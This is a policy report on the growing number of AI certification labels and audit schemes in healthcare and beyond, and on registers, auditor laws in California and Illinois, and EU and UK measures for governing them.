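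NCQA accredits health insurers, which use AI for tasks such as deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The draft standards that NCQA (2025) released for comment require a governing body for AI, a risk assessment before use, staff training and continuing monitoring. They also require the insurer to recheck the AI's performance after any modification. The insurer does this itself, as vendors do under AIUC-1. NCQA's training course *Health Plan Accreditation 201* confirms that the AI standards will apply to surveys from July 2027.

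The three reviews overlap heavily. All cover who is responsible for AI, staff training, how the organisation handles bias, and monitoring after a system goes live. URAC adds contracts with suppliers, and NCQA's draft adds a ban on letting software alone refuse treatment on medical grounds. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, says that CHAI's guidance and the Joint Commission's certificate are aligned and that this will greatly reduce confusion. That may be true for hospitals that follow both, but URAC and NCQA each wrote their own requirements.

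How much the overlap matters depends on who holds the certificates. If Pennick sells its chatbot to an American hospital, Pennick could have URAC's accreditation as a developer, the hospital could have the Joint Commission's certificate, and the patient's insurer could pass NCQA's survey. Nobody would have paid twice for the same check. But a health system that builds its own AI and also owns an insurer could face all of these reviews and have to explain its governance in each one. Fierce Healthcare reports that some organisations are already going through both URAC tracks at once.

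None of the three reviews approves an AI product. The Joint Commission's programme does not validate or certify individual tools. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". URAC states on its website that its accreditation does not certify the safety or effectiveness of AI systems, but the same page promotes it as a way for organisations to show that their AI systems are "safe, ethical and patient-centered". A hospital that reads only the promotional sentence could mistake the accreditation for evidence that a product is safe.

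The American College of Radiology comes closer to checking performance. According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, it has introduced Assess-AI, a service that measures how often an AI tool's findings agree with radiologists' reports once the tool is in use. The ARCH-AI label, however, relies on sites' own statements that they meet the programme's requirements, according to the college's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI*.

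CTA's standard would be no use to Pennick because it excludes generative AI, the kind that writes a chatbot's answers. CTA does not review the companies that claim to follow its standard and does not know how many there are.

Few organisations hold any of these certificates so far. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's certificate. URAC had accredited eight organisations by 4 September 2026, among them a pharmacy business, an online mental health service and a company that reviews medical claims. According to Griffin, organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation that regulators don't require, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. With so few certified organisations, the confusion that many labels might cause in healthcare is still mostly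 a prediction.

### Three more labels

Outside healthcare, new labels often come from firms that already sell audits. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, offers an AI Trust Mark that combines requirements from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Writing for Nemko in *The AI Trust Mark*, Fernández Peñalver (2026) says Samsung was the first company to obtain it. The mark can appear on a product, but she describes it as covering the organisation's governance processes, risk controls and accountability. South Korea also has its own label, AI+, built on the principles of ISO/IEC 42001, so a Korean manufacturer could have three certificates that all derive largely from one standard.

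The Ethical Tech Project, an American non-profit, certifies companies that sell tools for governing AI. Its first certificate went to Luminos.AI, whose press release, *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified* (2026), lists seven domains, including risk mapping, record-keeping and reports. The scheme's requirements come from NIST's framework, which Luminos.AI's chief executive helped write. A bank that bought the tool would know something about its supplier's software, but the certificate would not cover the bank's own AI systems.

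The third label is for publishers. The Alliance for Audited Media, a non-profit that audits American media companies, reviews how a publisher uses AI, including whether it tells readers about it, respects copyright and keeps a person responsible. The certification has been part of standard publisher membership since April 2026, according to the Alliance for Audited Media (2026). ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* reports a partnership, announced on 29 October 2026, to extend it internationally. MediaPost's *IAE Unveils 'AI Integrity' Certification For Ad Execs* reports that the Institute for Advertising Ethics announced its own AI certification in the same week that the Alliance released its standards.

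### How extra labels can leave buyers worse off

In a hypothetical market of 100 chatbot vendors of equal size, 30 earn a badge from a strict scheme that requires them to remove ten dangerous answers from every 10,000 conversations. Then an easier scheme opens that requires them to remove only four, and 40 vendors that had no badge join it.

A hospital that knows the difference between the badges is better off, because it now has some information about those 40 vendors, but one that checks only whether a vendor has a badge is worse off. Previously every badged vendor had met the strict requirement, and now only 30 of the 70 (43 per cent) have.

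The 30 strict vendors also have a reason to leave, because their badge costs more to earn and this hospital gives it no extra credit. Suppose some switch to the easy scheme and let their chatbots' safety drop to its level. Over 10,000 conversations per vendor, the strict scheme alone removed 300 dangerous answers. The 40 newcomers remove another 160, and each vendor that switches reduces the total by six. If 26 vendors switch, the total is 304 and patients are still slightly safer than before, but if 27 switch, it falls to 298 and they are slightly less safe.

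*Competing Environmental Labels* (Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon, 2014) models the same problem for environmental labels, comparing a label run by a campaigning organisation with one run by industry. It finds that the two labels together may benefit the environment less than the campaigners' label alone, even if both are completely accurate. The two together can also do more good, as they do in the example when fewer than 27 vendors switch.

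*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models consumers who are unsure how strict a label is. In the model, even slight uncertainty can remove much of a label's value to honest firms, and adding labels makes the uncertainty worse. Consumers also become suspicious of a label when a product with a bad reputation carries it, so a vendor that has done everything right can lose credibility because a careless vendor has the same label.

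"AI-free" labels already show this split between easy and strict schemes. The News International's *Global push grows for ‘Human-Made’ labels as AI use expand* reports that some badges can be downloaded with little scrutiny, while other schemes pay analysts to examine the work or audit each stage of publication. A reader who sees "human-made" on a book cover can't tell which kind it is without knowing the individual schemes. Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* adds that researchers find "human-made" hard to define because so much everyday software contains AI.

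Vendors can also shop for an auditor within a single scheme. Suppose each auditor would pass a borderline vendor 40 per cent of the time, and the auditors judge independently. A vendor that can approach three auditors and keep quiet about failures has a 78 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.6³), even if every auditor is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp reached a similar result for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, issuers have an incentive to shop when assets are complicated enough for honest agencies to disagree, and more competition between agencies makes the bias in ratings worse. Chatbots seem at least as hard to judge as bonds, so the result is a reason for concern, though nobody has measured auditor shopping in AI.

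Payment by the audited company can do more harm than honest disagreement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked afterwards were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. The auditors in the experiment were comparing a measurable pollutant with a legal limit. An AI auditor who judges whether a risk procedure is "adequate" has more room to be generous and would be harder to prove wrong.

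Firms also pay for duplicate audits, and the expense is hardest on small firms. Some of the repetition is useful, because if each auditor catches a given fault 60 per cent of the time, two working independently would catch it 84 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if both auditors read the same policy documents and neither tests the product.

### What a young field gains from many schemes

Nobody yet knows the best way to check an AI system, which is a good reason to let several schemes try. CDEI reviewed older industries and found that certification matures late, but it advised against waiting, arguing that an early start leaves more time to work out which model of certification suits AI.

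Some of the healthcare programmes are experiments. The radiology college intends to use what it learns from ARCH-AI to design its formal accreditation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*. Under NCQA's draft, insurers earn points in 2027 for submitting evidence, but NCQA does not score its content. NCQA then uses the submissions to set thresholds for 2028. This is a sensible way to write a realistic standard, but a pass in the first year would be weak evidence that an insurer manages its AI well, and a buyer who knew only that the insurer had passed would not realise this.

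Pressure on a scheme can raise its requirements as well as lower them. Kerri Haresign of CTA told Fierce Healthcare that the association quickly tightened its standard for step counters because companies in the industry said it was too easy to meet. Firms that can pass a hard test benefit when a scheme uses one, at least where customers understand the result.

Specialisation also makes a large total less alarming. A publisher's auditor needs to know about copyright, and a radiology reviewer about scans. The label for publishers will never appear in Aldermoor's tender, so it cannot confuse the hospital. A buyer would therefore learn little about any one purchase from a count of every AI label in the world. It is more useful to count the labels on a shortlist that make similar claims but differ in strictness. For Pennick and its competitors, there might be three or four.

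The end of CHAI's laboratory plan is another argument for having more than one scheme. A single national network might have given hospitals one result to compare, but a country that relied on the plan would have been left with nothing when it fell through.

### Environmental labels

Even environmental labels, which researchers have studied for years, have no agreed total. Ecolabel Index, a private directory, lists 456 in 199 countries. An OECD working paper by Guillaume Gruère (2013) used a broader definition and covered 544 schemes introduced between 1970 and 2012. The European Commission counted 230 sustainability labels and 100 green energy labels in the EU alone.

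The Commission also judged that half of these labels had weak verification or none, which is more informative than the count. This is hard to attribute to the number alone, since five labels in a market of ten could also be bad. But a shopper might learn ten labels, and would not learn 230.

Forestry offers evidence that competing labels can raise standards. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993 with the support of environmental groups, soon had rivals backed by the timber industry and landowners. Critics expected the easier schemes to lower standards. Christine Overdevest argues in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that public comparisons led the industry-backed schemes to tighten their rules over time. The comparisons seem to have been essential because they showed timber buyers and campaigners where each scheme fell short. AI schemes instead publish crosswalks,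 which match one scheme's requirements to another's, and the schemes' owners usually write them.

### The TRUSTe seal

The most direct evidence that a label can mislead comes from online privacy. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as unwanted software and junk email. About 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. The difference remained when the comparison was limited to complex commercial sites.

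Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites with the most to hide gain the most from a seal, while well-known shops don't need one, so a seal with lax checks tends to attract untrustworthy sites. Sites with the stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureaus, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The study has limits. About 95 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine by SiteAdvisor's measure. SiteAdvisor also tested for conduct that a privacy policy doesn't cover, so some sites may have met TRUSTe's actual requirements and still sent their customers junk email. Even so, the seal on those sites would have misled visitors who took it as a sign of general honesty.

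In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of telling the public that it recertified every company each year while skipping the yearly check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check.

TRUSTe was the best-known seal of its kind, so a crowded market doesn't explain its failure. That failure is a closer warning for AI schemes with cheap badges and few published failures than for ISO/IEC 42001, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to obtain. Those companies did not need a certificate to look respectable. Small, little-known vendors have a stronger motive to collect badges, and Pennick has three. Finding out whether these vendors are any worse than the rest would require testing certified and uncertified chatbots in the same way, as SiteAdvisor did with websites.

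## How could AI labels be tracked and governed?

No single tool fixes every problem with AI labels. Buyers misread what a certificate covers, and a public register can correct this by showing each certificate's limits. Vendors pay for overlapping checks, so schemes need rules for accepting one another's evidence. Weak checks are the hardest problem to correct, because a lax auditor can still fill in a register perfectly, so the remedies are rules about who may audit and on what terms. Accreditation bodies and lawmakers have already built versions of each tool, most of them for other industries.

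### What CertSearch records

The closest thing to a register of AI labels is IAF CertSearch, the global database where Aldermoor's buyer could look up Pennick's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. IAF (2023) required accredited certification bodies to upload their management-system certificates by 26 October 2024. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reports that they uploaded more than 1.4 million during the 12-month transition, bringing the total above 2.55 million. Johnston heads Quality Trade, which operates the database.

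Each entry must give the holder's legal name and address, every certified site, the certificate's number, standard, scope, and issue and expiry dates, and the names of the certification body and its accreditation body. It also shows whether the certificate is active, suspended or withdrawn. Certification bodies must update their data at least monthly and correct errors within two weeks. They must keep the status on record for at least three years after a decision, so Aldermoor could discover that a supplier lost its certificate in 2025.

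The scope field is the most useful one for a hospital. It must describe the certified activities, products and services at each site "without being misleading or ambiguous". A buyer can look it up without being the vendor's customer.

IAF CertSearch covers only management system certificates, and its operators have no plan to add product certificates, according to its FAQ. Pennick's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can appear there, but its AIUC-1 certificate and its laboratory report cannot. Users have to search for a specific company or certificate because they cannot browse or download a certification body's list, and free searches are limited to a few a day. Researchers therefore cannot use CertSearch to list every company with an AI certificate, and buyers cannot use it to find certified suppliers.

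Some certificates are missing from the IAF CertSearch database for legal reasons. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, tells certification bodies in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the upload rule. It says that publishing a client's certificate data without written consent may breach the confidentiality clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the programmes it considers particularly sensitive. By contrast, UKAS (2024) told British certification bodies that full compliance was imperative. Therefore, if a search finds no record of a certificate issued in Germany, it may be only because the certification body has not uploaded it.

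This difference may last. European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, reports that the proposed constitution of Global ACI, the successor to IAF, gives national law precedence over Global ACI's own requirements. DAkkS's argument is reasonable for defence suppliers and power stations, whose certificates can reveal sensitive sites, but much weaker for a vendor that prints its badge in a brochure. DAkkS accepts publication outside security-critical areas if the client has agreed to it in the certification contract, so an AI scheme could make that consent a condition of displaying its mark.

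It is also unclear whether ownership of the database has passed to Global ACI. IAF (2025) agreed in principle to transfer CertSearch to Global ACI by the end of 2025, but Global ACI's *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025) allowed for a later date and made the transfer depend on a contract with Quality Trade.

Buyers can already use the accreditation system in their tenders. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a model clause for requesting certificates from certification bodies whose accreditation body has signed Global ACI's recognition arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". That wording would help Aldermoor by excluding a certification body accredited for quality management but not for AI management. The clause does not require the certificate to cover the chatbot, so the hospital would have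 to add that requirement.

### The fields an AI register would need

CertSearch records facts about organisations. A register of AI labels would also have to describe products that change, tests that go out of date, and schemes that have no accreditation body. The last column below shows what an entry for Pennick's chatbot might look like under an invented scheme.

| Field | In CertSearch | Entry for Pennick's chatbot |
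|---|---|---|
| Object | Always a management system | The patient chatbot as a complete system |
| Version and configuration | No | Version 3, with booking switched off and no hospital leaflets |
| Requirements | Standard and scheme | July 2026 edition, without the optional rule on passing urgent cases to staff |
| Life-cycle stages | No | Evaluation |
| Depth of the check | No | Two weeks of outside testing; no access to training data |
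| Dates | Issue and expiry | Issued in July 2026; last tested on 9 October; next test due by 9 January 2027 |
| Exclusions | No | Accuracy of medical answers; documents that customers add |
| Status | Active, suspended or withdrawn | Active; suspended for nine days in October 2026 because a test was overdue |
| Changes that require a new check | No | A new model, new tools or a new group of users |
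| Bodies responsible | Certification body and accreditation body | The testers, the body that issued the certificate, and whoever approved each of them |

The exclusions field would help Aldermoor most, but vendors have the least reason to fill it in. The certification body should therefore write it, and should have to list anything a buyer would expect the certificate to cover but that it doesn't. The entry for a hospital chatbot should include "accuracy of medical answers" even if Pennick never claimed it.

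Publishing the date of each check would expose a scheme that stops checking. A public column of overdue reviews would have revealed the yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped, unless the company had entered false dates, and a regulator can prove that a date is false more easily than that a vague promise was broken. The status field has a similar effect, because a scheme owner must decide what leads to suspension before marking a certificate as suspended. AIUC, for example, would have to show what happens to a certificate after a failed quarterly test.

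For depth, a register could borrow the proposed AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, or something simpler for ordinary products.

The register only has to list the last version that somebody checked, so monthly updates can be enough even for a vendor like Pennick, which replaces its model every 42 days. Pennick has to display the version in service where the hospital can see it. If the two versions differ, the hospital can ask Pennick what has changed since the check.

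A register helps only the buyers who open it. Scheme owners could make that easier by licensing their marks only with a link or scannable code that opens the entry. They could also make a census of labels possible by letting anyone browse and download the register, which CertSearch does not allow.

Nobody has announced such a register. The EU AI Act provides for a database of systems that are high-risk because of their use, and providers will have to enter the details of any certificate from a notified body. Few entries will include a certificate, since most of these providers assess their own systems.

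Even a complete register would not make weak checks more rigorous. A scheme with easy requirements could fill in every field truthfully, and buyers would notice only if they compared its requirements with those of other schemes.

### California's registry of auditors

Two California laws enacted on 9 September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, cover the people who check AI systems. Many summaries describe earlier versions of these laws. Digests of AB 1405 that give a start date of 2027 are out of date. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) mentions a state AI commission, which does not appear in the enacted text further down the same page. In an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety.

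The enacted text of AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with California law. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 do not assess compliance with California law, so they probably do not require registration. If Pennick sold its chatbot in California, it could still display its three badges.

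A firm that registers has to supply:

- its name and contact details, and a description of its services in up to 500 words
- the California laws under which it audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable

The agency publishes this information and gives each firm a registration number, which the firm must display in its advertising for covered audits. The law sets no entry test, unlike Singapore's programme for testing firms. A buyer who looks up a California auditor will find the firm's own description of its methods, with trade secrets removed, but no independent assessment of them.

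Stricter rules apply once a firm starts an audit. It may not audit a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. Nobody working on the audit may look for a job with the client until it is over. The firm must also turn down work if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. If AIUC-1 audits came under this law, selling insurance to the certified companies might be such an interest. Writing the requirements probably would not break the ban on reviewing one's own work, because that ban concerns things the auditor built for the client.

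AB 1405 still lets a client choose and pay its auditor, so the usual pressure on auditors remains. The law does not include the random assignment or central payment that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment.

Its best provision for buyers requires the auditor to report the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that nobody assessed and any gaps in the evidence or access. This is close to the exclusions field in the table above. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it, so a customer would have to ask for a copy.

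Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. After giving the firm notice and a chance to correct the problem, it can remove the firm from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules on reports and independence, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

### Independent verification organisations

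SB 813 deals with auditors' competence, which AB 1405 largely leaves to the auditors. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must write the criteria and application process for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

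The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a system in operation, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market fee from a company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misstatements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated IVO reports each year on its methods and relevant changes to its funding and governance.

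The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a system in California. If somebody later sues over harm, an audit performed to one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it does not decide the case. The law sets a deadline for the criteria but none for the first designation.

One clause requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports or audits that applicants prepared for substantially similar requirements, if they also satisfy this law. A laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation might be able to submit its existing assessment instead of proving the same competence twice. This goes further than a crosswalk, because an official has to decide that the earlier evidence is good enough for a particular purpose. The work saved will depend on how broadly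 the agency interprets "substantially similar".

Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the two bills as complementary, and they do fit together, because AB 1405 can be used to remove dishonest auditors and SB 813 to identify skilled ones. Neither bill creates a register of certificates, so buyers will be able to look up an auditor but not the auditor's findings.

### Illinois and mandatory audits

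In early July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which covers a small group of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on such companies, and the only one of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

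Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days.

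| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it governs | Auditors of compliance with state law | Auditors that seek designation | Large frontier developers |
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Check on the auditor's competence | Left mainly to the auditor | Criteria for designation | Expertise required by law |
| What the public sees | The auditor's own details | The criteria and the agency's disclaimer | A summary and a redacted report |
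| Main date | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

Publication is the part of the Illinois law most worth copying, because outsiders can read what the auditors looked at, apart from redactions, and other auditors can criticise it. But the audit measures compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls. Aldermoor would not learn from it how a chatbot built on that developer's model answers questions about tablets.

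### Rules on the label itself

Lawmakers can also regulate the label. Since 27 September 2026, Directive (EU) 2024/825 has barred traders in the EU from showing consumers a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or comes from a public authority. The scheme's terms must be public and fair, and the scheme must be open to every trader that can meet its requirements. Its owner must consult experts and other interested parties on those requirements and be able to withdraw the label. A competent third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, must monitor compliance.

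Under a similar rule for AI, Pennick would have to drop its "Independently safety tested" badge, since no scheme backs it, but could still publish the laboratory's report. It could probably keep the ISO/IEC 42001 badge. AIUC-1 and BSI's Mark of Trust would have difficulty meeting the rule, because their owners do some or all of the checking themselves and would have to hand it to somebody else.

The directive also bans traders from making an environmental claim about a whole product or business if it is true of only one part. This second ban would suit AI even better. An AI version would stop a vendor from putting its dictation tool's certificate on the front of its chatbot brochure. It would address misread scope, and the rule on schemes some of the weak checking.

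This directive is the easiest European model to copy, because lawmakers would not have to agree on how to test an AI system. They would have to extend it beyond consumer sales, since many buyers of AI are hospitals, banks and other organisations. They would also need a new definition of the labels it covers, because sustainability labels concern environmental or social characteristics. Schemes could still differ in strictness, because every scheme that met the conditions could keep its label.

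### One European scheme in place of many

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 goes further by replacing national schemes with European ones. Once the European Commission adopts a certification scheme for a type of product or service, national schemes covering the same thing stop applying on a set date. Member states may not introduce new ones, but existing national certificates stay valid until they expire. A manufacturer that might have needed several certificates then needs only one.

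The Commission adopted the first such scheme in January 2024. It rests on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Several European countries had used the standard for decades and had agreed to recognise one another's certificates, so governments had little left to dispute. By contrast, after ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft scheme for cloud services in 2020, governments spent years disputing whether its strictest level should exclude providers subject to foreign laws.

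AI looks more like the cloud case, because there is no accepted method of testing a chatbot. Replacing schemes now would mean choosing a single scheme before anyone knows which checks work. It would also remove few labels, since the rule ends only schemes that public authorities have adopted. Private ones such as AIUC-1, CertifAIEd and BSI's assessments would continue.

The rule's timetable is worth copying, even if the rest of the rule is not. If AI schemes merge, setting a fixed end date and honouring existing certificates until they expire would spare vendors a second audit in the same year.

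### British plans for an assurance profession

Britain has so far concentrated on the people and firms that check AI systems. The government technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and put the market's value at about £1 billion in 2024. It forecast that the market would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall, which would take growth of about 30 per cent a year. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of this market.

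The roadmap considered several ways to improve assessors' work. Certification would cover their methods, accreditation would cover their firms, and professional standards would cover the individuals. Certification and accreditation both require an agreed description of good work, and few exist for AI. Work on professional standards can start earlier, with the skills and conduct expected of assessors.

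The government took up the professional route in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that a group led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, will write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, and map the information that assessors need to see. The mapping could be the most valuable task, because auditors of AI systems often cannot get the evidence. Pennick's assessors could point to a standard list when asking the model's developer for records.

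A code of ethics gives an assessor a reason to refuse to sign, but the firm can still lose the client as a result. The code would have more force if BCS or another body could expel members and if buyers asked for membership, but neither is settled. The government that produced the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor may change course.

A 2024 study of a New York City law illustrates why the definition of an auditor matters. The law requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and colleagues in the United States interviewed 16 people who worked under it. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed widely over who counted as a legitimate auditor because the law was not clear enough. Vendors and employers relied on their own interpretations, which the researchers thought failed to protect applicants.

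California may run into the same problem. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as anyone who assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party, which could describe a professor, an accountancy firm or a start-up with a set of prompts. The agency can adopt further professional standards, which would make its registry much more useful.

### Cost, timing, capture and false approval

Critics of these measures often raise cost first. The California Assembly's *AB 1405* reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, wrote to the legislature that AI audits are expensive and the field is still developing. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records a 2025 state estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, though this was for an earlier version of the bill. Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of the programme,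 but they could come close to it. If 100 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, and if 500 did, each would pay $10,000. Even $10,000 would be a large expense for a two-person laboratory, though a minor one for a large accountancy firm.

Either fees scaled to revenue or some public funding would solve most of the cost problem for small vendors. A register of certificates should be cheaper for vendors, since certification bodies already hold the information for nearly every field. The European approach to labels is harder on small vendors, because those that cannot afford a scheme would lose their seal. They could still publish test reports, which are more informative, but readers may trust a report less than a logo.

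Another objection is that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason at a hearing reported by Citizen Portal. The co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, who supports the bill, answered that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison doesn't help much, because financial auditors have agreed accounting rules and AI auditors have no equivalent.

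A better reply to the Chamber is that some measures are easy to reverse. If a register lacks a field it needs, its operator can add one. Registration doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of testing chatbots, and SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The Chamber's argument is much stronger against abolishing rival schemes, because a scheme is hard to rebuild after its staff have left. It also has some force against banning labels that have no scheme behind them, since a careful new laboratory might have no scheme to join.

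Large companies could also shape the rules in their favour. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the systems best but also have the most to gain from easy criteria. The groups must also include AI safety experts, and the agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations as appropriate and report the groups' findings to the legislature. SB 813 does not fix how many seats each side gets. Publishing who attended and what they proposed would let outsiders judge how much influence companies had. The European Ombudsman is seeking this kind of disclosure for the EU's AI standards.

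Accountancy firms may also benefit. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and audit reports if they follow their own professional standards, while other auditors must adapt to new ones. This avoids regulating accountants twice, and their standards are long established. But it gives them an advantage in a market where experience of attacking language models may matter more than experience of auditing accounts.

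The new laws are weakest at answering the objection that registration could be mistaken for official approval. Both California laws require the agency to state on its website that the state is endorsing nobody, but customers will see a state-issued registration number in an auditor's advertisement and may never visit the website. The number is also likely to influence them, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals raised trust among people who already trusted the institution behind them.

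The state could require auditors to print "registered with the state, which has not assessed our work" beside their registration number, and require vendors that hire an IVO to add that the state has not assessed their product. Neither law requires this wording, but AB 1405 already requires the number to be displayed clearly and conspicuously, and the agency has until 2029 to write its regulations.
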